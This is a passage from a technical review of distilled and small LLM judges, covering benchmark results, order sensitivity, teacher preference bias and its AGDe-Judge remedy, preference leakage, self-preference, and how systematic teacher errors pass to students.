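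Small models lose many points under this rule. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that swapping the order of the answers changed Llama 3.1 8B's verdict on 40.3% of JudgeBench pairs and 19.2% of MT-Bench pairs. Its consistent accuracy on JudgeBench therefore couldn't exceed 59.7%. Repeating 100 pairs in the original order changed no verdicts, so the changes came from the swap rather than random variation.

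Selene Mini's score of 21.1% doesn't necessarily mean that it would do worse than a coin toss if it judged each pair once. It could be right half the time in each order and still score 21.1% if its verdict changed with the order on about 58% of the pairs.

The table shows part of Xu and colleagues' comparison. The first three benchmarks use consistent accuracy, while the last two use ordinary accuracy, with each pair shown once.

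| Evaluator | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench | When2Call | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene Mini, 8B | 21.1 | 12.4 | 56.0 | 53.3 | 71.9 |
| RISE-Judge, 7B | 44.6 | 34.7 | 47.2 | 61.3 | 77.2 |
| RM-R1, 14B | 46.9 | 43.7 | 19.9 | 64.0 | 79.6 |
| FARE, 8B | 55.7 | 51.1 | 80.3 | 63.8 | 79.2 |
| FARE, 20B | 64.3 | 57.1 | 76.7 | 74.4 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, general-purpose | 52.3 | 43.6 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 79.9 |
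| gpt-oss-20B, general-purpose | 59.4 | 50.5 | 61.3 | 71.7 | 89.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, general-purpose | 70.3 | 58.3 | 70.0 | 77.8 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5 | 84.9 | 79.6 | 75.8 | 87.0 | 93.8 |

The scoring rule can't explain the whole drop, because Selene Mini also scored only 53.3% on PPE Correctness, where guessing gives 50%. The content of the tests also matters. An evaluator can do well on much of RewardBench by recognising a helpful or safe reply, but JudgeBench and PPE Correctness consist of problems with objectively right answers, which the evaluator often has to be able to solve itself. A student can learn its teacher's manner of judging without gaining the knowledge the teacher relies on.

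General-purpose models are hard for specialised evaluators to beat. On JudgeBench, Qwen3-8B beat every specialised evaluator of up to 14 billion parameters that Xu and colleagues listed, apart from their own. The 8-billion-parameter version of FARE was only 3.4 points ahead of Qwen3-8B on JudgeBench and was one point behind it on PPE Correctness. Some of the older evaluators are at a disadvantage because they were trained from weaker models. This is a practical problem, because a general-purpose model released a year later may overtake a specialised one.

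FARE did much better on When2Call, which tests judgements about when and how a model should use software tools. Both versions beat GPT-5. Xu and colleagues had created training data for tool use, so this result supports training an evaluator on the kind of task it will judge. But FARE was trained on its own critiques, so the result doesn't show that imitating a proprietary teacher would work as well.

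#### Familiar questions and new ones

*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests separately what a distilled student remembers from training and what it can apply to new tasks. The student judges which way to proceed at decision points in long tasks. On questions from its training set, its accuracy with the options shown in a single order rose from 48.6% to 92.9%. The table shows its results on 390 engineering questions from tasks outside the training set.

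| | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over the two orders | 42.7% | 62.4% |
| Right in both orders | 30.0% | 47.9% |
| Right in only one order | 25.4% | 29.0% |

The last row is twice the difference between the other two. GPT-5.6 Sol, a proprietary model from 2026, scored 56.9% under the two-order rule, so distillation closed about two-thirds of the gap to it. The student had clearly learned something that applied to new tasks, though much less than you would expect from its 92.9%. Training corrected many of the student's wrong choices but didn't make it less sensitive to order.

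### Narrow tasks

Students can match their teachers very closely when the task is narrow and well defined. For example, Hwang and colleagues trained a Llama 3 8B student on GPT-4o's judgements, and it reached F1 scores of 96.3 and 94.7 on two tasks, judging whether a solution used a fact at all and whether it used the fact correctly. The paper is inconsistent about which task got the higher score. In the main text it is correct use, but in the appendix, which describes the test in more detail, it is any use.

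Both scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, and nobody compared the student's decisions with people's. Even a perfect match would not show that the task captures what matters. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked what a nuclear fission reactor does explains that the reactor's heat produces steam to drive turbines, then chooses the option that the reactor generates electricity directly. The evaluation credits the model with using all seven facts correctly, although its final answer is wrong.

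*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) compares a narrow student with both its teacher and people. The student is an 8-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-5's judgements of how-to instructions to find any failure serious enough to stop the reader from reaching the goal. For example, one set of instructions for selling a share in a jointly owned flat left out the 30 days that the co-owners have to make an offer.

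The student agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5% of cases and with the majority of human annotators on 80.5%. Five leading models, tested on 200 examples, agreed with people 76.5% to 83.0% of the time. With a sample of that size, a difference of two or three points could easily be chance, so the student may be as good as those models at this task. Much of its disagreement with people is probably not due to distillation, since the five models disagreed with people about as often.

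### Small and specialised judges in 2026

Recent comparisons suggest that a builder should test an ordinary small model before training or downloading a specialised one. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested Prometheus 2 and four safety filters on tasks such as spotting illegal advice, personal information or harm to a brand's reputation. Each of the five did worse on average than Qwen2.5 7B with a simple prompt. Prometheus 2 beat it only on personal information.

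The test put Prometheus 2 at a disadvantage because the model was trained to give scores from 1 to 5, usually with a reference answer, but here had to give yes-or-no verdicts, mostly without one. The datasets are also small, totalling 534 items, and one person labelled them all. Still, an evaluator promoted for applying custom criteria should be able to handle a new criterion and a simpler scale. Granite 3 Guardian, one of the safety filters, did better than Qwen on four of the six datasets that fell within its intended use, so specialised training did help where it matched the task.

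In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 small models that had not been specially trained as judges. The best, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, scored 89.6% at judging whether answers to maths, science and general reasoning questions were correct. It answered in a single word, without writing a critique.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the judges could see the correct answer and because most of the answers to some question sets were right. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the two models that supplied the answers solved 95% and 82%, so a judge that always replied "correct" would have been right about 89% of the time.

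Phi-4 did much worse at rating the overall quality of conversations from MT-Bench. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.21 with those of two large open-weight models, which put it ninth among the judges. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, came first with 0.57. Laddha and colleagues used the large models' scores as the standard for this test, so it measures agreement with stronger models, not with people. For summaries, they compared the judges' scores with human scores.

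## How students inherit the teacher's preference for its own writing

Language models tend to rate their own answers higher than other judges do, which researchers call self-preference. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines it as a model rating its own text above other texts that people consider equally good. If a teacher such as GPT-4 overrates its own answers, a student trained on its verdicts and critiques can learn to overrate the same kind of answer.

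Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, named the result teacher preference bias. They define it for pairs in which the teacher wrote one answer and an unrelated model wrote the other:

P(student picks the teacher's answer) ≫ P(teacher's answer is better)

Most of the early distilled evaluators were trained on GPT-4's judgements, and GPT-4 also wrote many of the answers in the benchmarks that developers use. An evaluator that inherited GPT-4's preference for its own writing would make a new chatbot look worse than it is when compared with GPT-4. If the evaluator's scores were used as rewards in training, they would push the chatbot towards GPT-4's style.

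### One student, two teachers

Liu and colleagues trained one copy of Mistral-7B-Instruct on GPT-4's judgements and another on the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements of the same pairs. They did this once with Auto-J's training pairs and once with 2,000 pairs from the Preference Collection.

The first test used MT-Bench pairs in which GPT-4 had written one of the answers. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 62.8% of these comparisons. After training on Auto-J's pairs, the student taught by GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's answer in 66.5% of them, and the student taught by GPT-4 did so in 75.3%. Both students favoured GPT-4 more than people did, so the choice of teacher can account for only the 8.8-point difference between the two students.

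The second test used part of OffsetBias, a benchmark of pairs in which the worse answer is meant to look attractive. Liu and colleagues kept pairs in which GPT-4 wrote the worse answer, after prompts that deliberately misled it, sent it off topic or asked for factual errors, and another model wrote the better one. The table shows accuracy on these pairs and on two ordinary sets with human votes.

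| Student's training | OffsetBias | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 57.1% | 46.2% |
| Auto-J pairs, GPT-3.5 as teacher | 26.9% | 69.5% | 56.5% |
| Auto-J pairs, GPT-4 as teacher | 18.2% | 70.0% | 58.3% |
| Preference Collection pairs, GPT-3.5 as teacher | 31.4% | 68.1% | 53.8% |
| Preference Collection pairs, GPT-4 as teacher | 25.3% | 73.4% | 58.5% |

GPT-4 was the better teacher for ordinary pairs but the worse one for OffsetBias. The student trained on its judgements of Auto-J's pairs chose OffsetBias's deliberately bad answer more than four times out of five. However, the untrained model also chose it about two times out of three, so the OffsetBias pairs are hard for a small model whichever teacher is used.

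In the Preference Collection, GPT-4 wrote both answers in every pair, so the student could not have learned that GPT-4 usually wins. It still did six points worse on OffsetBias than the student taught by GPT-3.5, probably because it had learned to reward qualities common in GPT-4's writing. Excluding pairs that compare the teacher's answers with other models' answers may therefore not prevent the bias.

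Two examples in the paper support this reading. In a record from Auto-J's training data, two answers fact-check a short text about life after humans. GPT-4 prefers the longer answer for its "information richness" and its citations, although that answer cites no source and ends its check of one claim with "Could not tell". In a pair from OffsetBias, a user asks for two topics for a persuasive essay. One answer gives two suitable topics in a sentence each. The other gives two topics for a classroom debate, with long lists of pros and cons, and the judge prefers it for its vividness and depth of knowledge.

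### Do the verdicts or the critiques carry the bias?

To separate the effect of the verdicts from that of the critiques, Liu and colleagues repeated the training using only pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had chosen the same winner. Both students then trained on identical verdicts, so any remaining difference between them had to come from the critiques.

| OffsetBias accuracy | GPT-3.5 as teacher | GPT-4 as teacher | Gap |
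|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J, all pairs | 26.9% | 18.2% | 8.7 points |
| Auto-J, same verdicts | 23.0% | 18.0% | 5.0 points |
| Preference Collection, all pairs | 31.4% | 25.3% | 6.1 points |
| Preference Collection, same verdicts | 32.0% | 24.7% | 7.3 points |

A gap remained in both datasets, which is good evidence that some of the bias comes from the critiques. Even when the verdict is right, a critique that praises depth and richness trains the student to look for those qualities.

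The evidence that the verdicts also contribute is weaker. Liu and colleagues argue that they do, because the gap between the two students is smaller when the verdicts match. But the gap shrank only on Auto-J's pairs, where the student taught by GPT-3.5 got worse and the other hardly changed.

One reason may be that Auto-J's verdicts had already passed a label filter. If the remaining verdicts favour GPT-4's style, people favoured it too on those pairs. An ordinary label filter therefore did not stop the student from inheriting the preference.

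### AGDe-Judge

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy called AGDe-Judge (short for Assistant-Guided Debiasing). It adds a second model, the assistant, which should be cheap, reasonably good at judging and free of any preference for the teacher's answers. They tried GPT-3.5-Turbo and the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in this role. The method has five steps:

1. The assistant judges the same pairs as the teacher, which gives a second set of verdicts and critiques.
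2. The builder takes 1,000 pairs on which both models chose the same winner and uses DPO to train an auxiliary model, here Llama 2 7B, to prefer the winning answers.
3. The auxiliary model is used to calculate a reward margin for every record in both sets, and the builder drops records with a margin below a threshold.
4. For each remaining pair, the assistant lists the serious flaws in both answers without saying which is better. It then receives this list with the original critique and writes a new critique that ends in a decision.
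5. The student trains on the new critiques by SFT.

The margin in the third step is:

*t* = [log π(*w*) − log π_ref(*w*)] − [log π(*l*) − log π_ref(*l*)]

Here *w* is the answer marked as the winner in the record, *l* is the loser, π is the probability under the auxiliary model and π_ref is the probability before its DPO training. Suppose that this training raised the log-probability of answer B in the coat example by 4 and lowered that of answer A by 3. If B is marked as the winner, the margin is 4 − (−3) = 7, which is above the threshold of 5 that worked best. The filter drops the record if A is marked as the winner, because the margin is then −7. It also drops a record with a margin of 1, because the difference between the answers under the auxiliary model is too small to confirm the verdict.

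The table compares AGDe-Judge with simpler ways of using the same two models. GPT-3.5 is the assistant. The third column shows how often the student chose GPT-4's answer on the MT-Bench pairs, where people chose it 62.8% of the time. The last column shows the average accuracy on six ordinary benchmarks.

| What the student learned from | OffsetBias | Chose GPT-4's answer | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
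| GPT-4 only | 18.2% | 75.3% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 only | 26.9% | 66.5% | 75% |
| Both, mixed without filtering | 19.4% | 71.5% | 74% |
| GPT-4 only, after the margin filter | 20.7% | 71.9% | 77% |
| Both, by averaging the weights of two students | 29.3% | 73.2% | 76% |
| AGDe-Judge | 39.1% | 68.7% | 77% |

AGDe-Judge gave the best result on OffsetBias and did no worse on ordinary pairs. Filtering GPT-4's records by margin did equally well on ordinary pairs but removed little of the bias, presumably because it left GPT-4's critiques unchanged.

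When Liu and colleagues left out parts of the method, OffsetBias accuracy was 27.4% with the margin filter but no rewriting, and 33.5% with rewriting but no filter. Removing the filter also lowered MT-Bench accuracy, from 71.5% for the full method to 67.9%. Without the list of flaws, OffsetBias accuracy also fell, to 32.0% when the assistant only rephrased the teacher's critique and to 27.1% when it saw the teacher's critique beside its own and wrote a third.

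A method that relies on an assistant model could replace the student's preference for the teacher's writing with a preference for the assistant's. Liu and colleagues checked for this using pairs in which GPT-3.5 had written one of the answers. People chose GPT-3.5's answer in 68.0% of cases and the AGDe-Judge student chose it in 66.1%, so there was no sign of a new bias.

With Qwen as the assistant, AGDe-Judge scored 37.3% on OffsetBias and chose GPT-4's answer in 69.4% of the MT-Bench pairs. A student that learned from Qwen alone scored 36.0% and chose GPT-4's answer in 67.6%. A builder concerned only with teacher preference bias could therefore get nearly the whole benefit by leaving GPT-4 out. The argument for AGDe-Judge is that it also keeps GPT-4's strengths, and its average accuracy on the six benchmarks was about two points higher than the Qwen-only student's.

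The evidence has other limits. GPT-4 is the only strong teacher in the study, and Liu and colleagues leave Claude and DeepSeek to future work. The training sets have at most about 3,400 pairs, far fewer than the 100,000 judgements behind JudgeLM. The result also depends heavily on the threshold: OffsetBias accuracy fell to 27.7% with a threshold of 0 instead of 5, and to 23.9% with a threshold of 10. The paper compares thresholds on the same benchmarks it uses to report its results, which may overstate the best one's accuracy. The AGDe-Judge student still preferred GPT-4's deliberately bad answer in about six pairs out of ten, but few real answers are bad on purpose, so this figure is a poor guide to how often the student would be wrong in normal use.

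### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour models that have learned from its answers. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the builders of Auto-J) examines what happens when the model that generates a chatbot's training data is related to the model that judges the chatbot.

In one study, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Researchers then trained a copy of an open-weight base model on each set of answers, producing three chatbots. Each of the three large models judged the chatbots against one another. The chatbots only answer questions and are not evaluators.

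The preference leakage score compares how two judges treat the same pair of chatbots. The paper gives these win rates for two chatbots trained from Mistral 7B:

| Judge | Chatbot trained on GPT-4o's answers | Chatbot trained on Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

The GPT-4o chatbot's average win rate is (55.1 + 36.8) ÷ 2 = 45.95%. The 55.1% it receives from GPT-4o as judge is 19.9% above that average. The Gemini chatbot's average is 54.05%, and the 63.2% it receives from Gemini as judge is 16.9% above that. The score is the mean of these two percentage differences, 18.4%, and would be zero if the judges agreed completely.

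The score shows that the judges lean in opposite directions, but not which of them is biased. People also judged answers to 100 of the questions, and compared with their judgements, Gemini favoured its own chatbots most and Llama favoured its own least. This fits the scores for other pairs of judges. With chatbots trained from Mistral 7B, the average score over two benchmarks was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama.

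Li and colleagues also varied the relation between the judge and the data source, using GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between the data source and the judge | Score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The data source was trained on the judge's answers, and answered the same prompts | 19.3% |
| The same, but with different prompts | 22.3% |
| Two models from one series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
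| Two models from one company but different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

The two middle-ranking results are surprisingly high. A Mistral model was trained on the judge's answers and then generated the training data for a new Mistral model. The judge still favoured the new model, so the preference persisted through two rounds of imitation.

#### What the judges respond to

When Li and colleagues asked each judge whether an answer came from a model trained on its own output, the judges were right 41% to 53% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. But a small text classifier could tell the three chatbots apart with 82.4% accuracy. The chatbots had picked up recognisable traits, and the judges favoured those traits without identifying their source.

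To find out which habits mattered, the researchers had Qwen3-8B rewrite the answers while keeping their meaning. For the GPT and Gemini pair, removing the style lowered the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%. For the Llama and Gemini pair, removing the style lowered the score only from 18.8% to 14.6%. Style therefore explains a good part of the preference but not all of it. The score was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as maths, and higher on writing and programming.

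The score also depended on how the chatbot was trained. It was 23.6% after SFT on a model's answers, but only 5.2% when the model had just chosen between answers for DPO. Smaller chatbots also tended to have higher scores, possibly because they learn the data's surface features more readily than its content.

#### Correcting the judge

The researchers tested remedies on pairs with human labels, using GPT-4 as the judge. In each pair, one answer came from a chatbot related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna. They measured error bias, which is the difference between two error rates:

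error bias = (share of the other answer's rightful wins that went to the related answer) − (share of the related answer's rightful wins that went to the other answer)

A judge that wrongly chose the related answer in 30% of the first kind of case and wrongly rejected it in 12% of the second would have an error bias of 18 points, close to GPT-4's 17.8.

Telling GPT-4 to be impartial changed the error bias to 18.3, and paraphrasing the text changed it to 18.7. Having GPT-4 reason step by step lowered it to 15.6. Contextual calibration, which estimates the judge's bias from similar held-out examples and adjusts each new verdict accordingly, worked best and lowered the error bias to 7.3. Subtracting one fixed correction from every verdict made it worse (20.7), so the bias evidently differs from one kind of case to another.

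Calibration should suit open-weight evaluators because their users can read the probability of each verdict directly. It needs held-out examples that resemble the answers being tested, and a new generation of chatbots would probably require a new set.

#### Does this apply to a distilled evaluator?

Li and colleagues' definition of inheritance includes a judge trained on the data source's output, which could cover an evaluator trained on GPT-4's critiques. However, they tested only the reverse case, in which the data source had learned from the judge. Their results therefore don't show how a distilled evaluator would treat chatbots trained on its teacher's answers.

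An evaluator trained on GPT-4's critiques probably favours chatbots that imitate GPT-4. The students in Liu and colleagues' experiments overrated GPT-4's own answers, and a chatbot trained on GPT-4's answers writes in some of the same ways. To test this directly, researchers could train one evaluator on GPT-4's critiques and another on an unrelated teacher's, then have both compare a chatbot that imitates GPT-4 with one that doesn't.

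There is some evidence from judges of images and text. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight model, tends to favour its successors, which reuse parts of its training data. Here too, the earlier model is judging the later ones.

A study with newer models found no consistent effect. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students, using examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured models trained on Claude's writing, its scores should have risen relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the coaches saw more of the data. Of the fourteen changes measured, seven for each coach, three were clearly in that direction and six were clearly in the opposite one. The test is indirect, because even the coaches with the least training had learned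 only from Claude's examples, so it would miss a preference that was already present after 1,000 examples.

### When the preference is deserved

A strong model often prefers its own answer because the answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on maths, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked. Each judge compared its own answers with those of seven other models. On maths problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was correct about 95% of the time.

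But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own in 86% of cases. The two findings are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose that, in 100 pairs with exactly one right answer, the model's own answer is right in 90. It chooses itself in all 90, and also in nine of the ten where it is wrong. Then 90 of its 99 votes for itself are correct, even though it misjudged 90% of the pairs in which its own answer was wrong. A builder who checked only the share of correct self-votes would miss these misjudged pairs, which are the harmful records in the training data.

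Even those errors need not be due to self-preference. A model that can't solve a problem will also find it hard to judge the solutions. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

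The baseline for self-preference is the probability a judge gives another model's wrong answer when comparing it with the same better answer as its own wrong answer. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0% of being the better one, 19.3 points above the baseline, which implies about 43% for other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own wrong maths answers slightly less than other models' wrong answers. Over more than 37,000 comparisons, only 10.4% of what earlier methods had counted as self-preference exceeded the baseline. This remainder was concentrated in larger models and in certain tasks.

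Part of the failure on OffsetBias may reflect how hard the pairs are. Comparing two teachers partly controls for this, since both students were given the same answers. But GPT-4 wrote all the bad answers in that test. If its student preferred another model's long, confident bad answers just as often, the fault would be a general preference for elaborate text, and "teacher preference bias" would be a misleading name. Liu and colleagues don't report that comparison.

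The two studies also differ on whether reasoning helps. Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before deciding, and least often when they had been trained for long reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues, using the stricter baseline, found that reasoning had an inconsistent effect and seemed to increase excess self-preference in Qwen models.

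### Newer teachers

Nobody seems to have repeated the two-teacher experiment with a 2026 model as the teacher, but studies of current models as judges show that self-preference persists.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote each one. The researchers could therefore compare the rank each answer got from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven.

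| Model | Average rank of its answers | Places gained from its own judge | Own score minus other judges' score (scale 0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
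| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5 placed its answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges usually put that answer first too, so most of its high ranking was deserved by the panel's standard. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did but still ranked them more than two places higher, probably because it gave low scores in general. A builder who checked only a teacher's scores could therefore miss that the teacher strongly prefers its own answers when comparing them with others.

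The preference persisted even though the judges could not see the authors' names, and showing the names reduced it by only 0.09 places. Removing the rubric left it about the same, at 1.26 places. Because the doctors' review was unfinished, an answer's "deserved" place is the one that other models gave it.

Precise rubrics don't eliminate self-preference either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer follows a stated instruction. Some judges were over 50% more likely to pass an answer that had failed a criterion if the answer was their own. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Combining several judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

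Teachers differ in how much they favour their own writing, so it makes sense to measure this bias before buying a large dataset. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings and found differences from −38% to +90% on one benchmark, where a negative value means the model rated itself lower. A builder could have a few candidate teachers judge the same several hundred pairs, including some of their own answers, and compare the results with human votes. The trained student needs the same check, because its preference may be stronger or weaker than its teacher's.

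## Other errors that pass from teacher to student

Whether a student inherits a teacher's errors depends largely on whether they are random or systematic. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes random error as variation that pushes labels in no particular direction, and systematic error as a consistent departure from what the labels should measure. For example, a teacher's errors are random if it scores the same answer sometimes 3 and sometimes 4, and systematic if it gives every long answer a point too many.

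### Scattered and concentrated errors

Suppose a teacher judges 10,000 pairs and gets 1,000 wrong. In 1,250 of the pairs, the worse answer is longer. The table shows two ways the errors could be distributed.

| Teacher's errors | On the 1,250 pairs where the worse answer is longer | On the other 8,750 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 125 (10%) | 875 (10%) |
| Concentrated | 1,000 (80%) | 0 |

During SFT, a student learns how often each verdict follows each kind of input. If the teacher's errors are scattered, the right verdict is the more common one for every kind of pair. A student that learned these frequencies perfectly and always gave the likelier verdict would then make no errors, unlike its teacher. But when the errors are concentrated, the wrong verdict is more common whenever the worse answer is longer, and the same student would get all 1,250 of those pairs wrong, 250 more than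 the teacher did.

Real students don't learn perfectly, so random errors harm them too, but more data reduces the harm. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) proves this for a simple student that fits a linear formula with *d* coefficients to *n* of the teacher's scores:

expected error = *b* + τ²*d* ÷ (*n* − *d* − 1)

Here *b* comes from the teacher's systematic error and τ² is the variance of its random error. With *d* = 10, τ² = 1 and *b* = 0.05, the random part falls from 0.1 with 111 examples to 0.001 with 10,011, while *b* stays at 0.05. If people's scores had no systematic error but twice the random variance, the teacher's scores would produce the better student only with fewer than 211 examples. An evaluator is far more complicated than a linear formula, but the result shows why a consistent, slightly biased teacher can look best in a small trial and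 do worse at full scale.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured the difference on a small classifier that picks one of several named options. They trained it on 2,818 examples written by a language model and replaced some of the labels with wrong ones.

| Wrong labels added | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | −0.2 points |
| 20%, at random | −3.4 points |
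| 40%, at random | −8.7 points |
| 20%, always the option most easily confused with the right one | −7.4 points |

The concentrated errors did about as much damage as discarding four-fifths of the clean data. Each result comes from a single run, and the errors in the last row differ from the others in two ways, being both consistent and plausible. Real errors seem to resemble those in the last row. When a model from another family relabelled the test items, it chose the easily confused option in about half of its disagreements on the multiple-choice items.

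*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports a similar contrast for models learning addition. The models tolerated random replacement of up to 80% of the labels in one training stage, but errors in data they had generated did more harm than random errors in similarly accurate data.

This limits what a builder gains by removing labels on which the teacher contradicts itself. In *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024), small classifiers trained only on GPT-4's fully consistent labels had an F1 score 0.004 lower than those trained on all its labels. Filtering may have failed to help partly because it shrank the training set by about a fifth, but mainly because the errors it removed were mostly random and did little harm.

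Training several students on the same teacher won't reveal the teacher's systematic errors either, because an error the teacher makes every time reaches all the students alike. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) proves, again for linear students, that differences between students grow with the teacher's random noise.

### Position and length

Current judges still favour the answer they see first. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, reports this bias for every criterion and language it tested. When judges compared the overall quality of two answers in both orders, they chose whichever answer came first in 16.4% of comparisons and whichever came second in 5.4%. Order-swapped training data can stop the student from learning a general preference for one position. Length bias has no equivalent remedy, because a program can't make the longer answer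 the shorter one without changing its content.

Pairs of answers that people rated as ties give a fairly clean measure of length bias, since neither answer should win. When a judge in *PRIMEAPE* picked a winner in such a pair, it chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. The figure ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish, so a student trained on several languages could inherit a stronger length bias in some than in others.

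Teachers also differ in the direction of their length bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested judges on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. On a scale where positive scores mean a preference for the longer answer, Llama and two Gemini models scored between +0.24 and +0.44, GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude scored −0.12. A student of Claude might therefore need correcting in the opposite direction from a student of Gemini. When the shorter answer was missing part of the content, all the judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

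In *OffsetBias* (2024), length influenced a trained evaluator only when the bad answer was more than twice as long as the good one, so a test with answers of similar length could miss this bias.

There is some direct evidence that the choice of teacher affects how biased the student becomes. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) trained students on reasoning from different teachers, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. The students differed in how easily biases misled them, and the one trained on GPT-4o's reasoning did best. A student trained only on verdicts did worse than those trained on a teacher's reasoning, so critiques can also make a student less biased.

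### Invented flaws and missed errors

A critique can describe a flaw that the answer doesn't have. In the coat example, the teacher might write that answer B never gives the size of the second change, although B gives it as $15.

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* measures how often a teacher's complaints are justified. The teacher, an open-weight Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, listed the errors in 85 wrong maths solutions without seeing the right answers. A larger Qwen model that had the right answers then checked each complaint. Between 73% and 81% of the complaints were valid, depending on how far the teacher could still recover from the mistakes in the solution.

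A strong proprietary teacher would probably do better on the same problems. But the experiment covered only wrong solutions, so it doesn't measure how often a teacher invents errors in correct ones. That is probably most likely when the teacher is told to list only shortcomings, as GPT-4 was for Auto-J's single answers.

The opposite failure is to accept a wrong answer. In the same study, a wrong solution could mislead a model that could have solved the problem alone. The teacher continued the student's solutions from various points. When it started from scratch, 1% of its attempts ended in the student's wrong answer, compared with 35% when it continued from near the end of the student's solution. The share of its criticisms that were valid stayed about the same, so it could still recognise mistakes when asked to look for them. Explicitly asking a grader to find errors may therefore be safer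 than asking for a general impression, though it also encourages the grader to invent them.

If the teacher can't solve a problem, its errors depend on which wrong answers look convincing. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A teacher with the same misconception would accept that option from almost any model, consistently enough for the student to learn the same error. Giving the teacher a correct reference answer prevents many of these errors.

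### Strictness and leniency

Strong models can be strict judges. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) had models translate English requirements into logical formulas. Judges then decided whether each translation meant the same as an expert's formula. Two experts checked 599 of the translations. The table gives each judge's agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

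| Judge | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.16 |

These values are probably lower than they would be on ordinary data, because the researchers deliberately chose many translations on which the judges disagreed. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 both rejected 1,167 translations that Llama accepted. The experts had checked some of these, and agreed with Llama on 160 and with the GPT models on 26. Most of these translations differed from the reference only in a name, such as "patient_discharged" instead of "discharged", a difference the judges were instructed to accept.

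A student trained on either GPT model's verdicts would probably learn to reject harmless rewording. Using one model to filter the other's verdicts wouldn't help, because the filter would keep every rejection of the translations just described, and about 86% of the rejections the experts checked were wrong.

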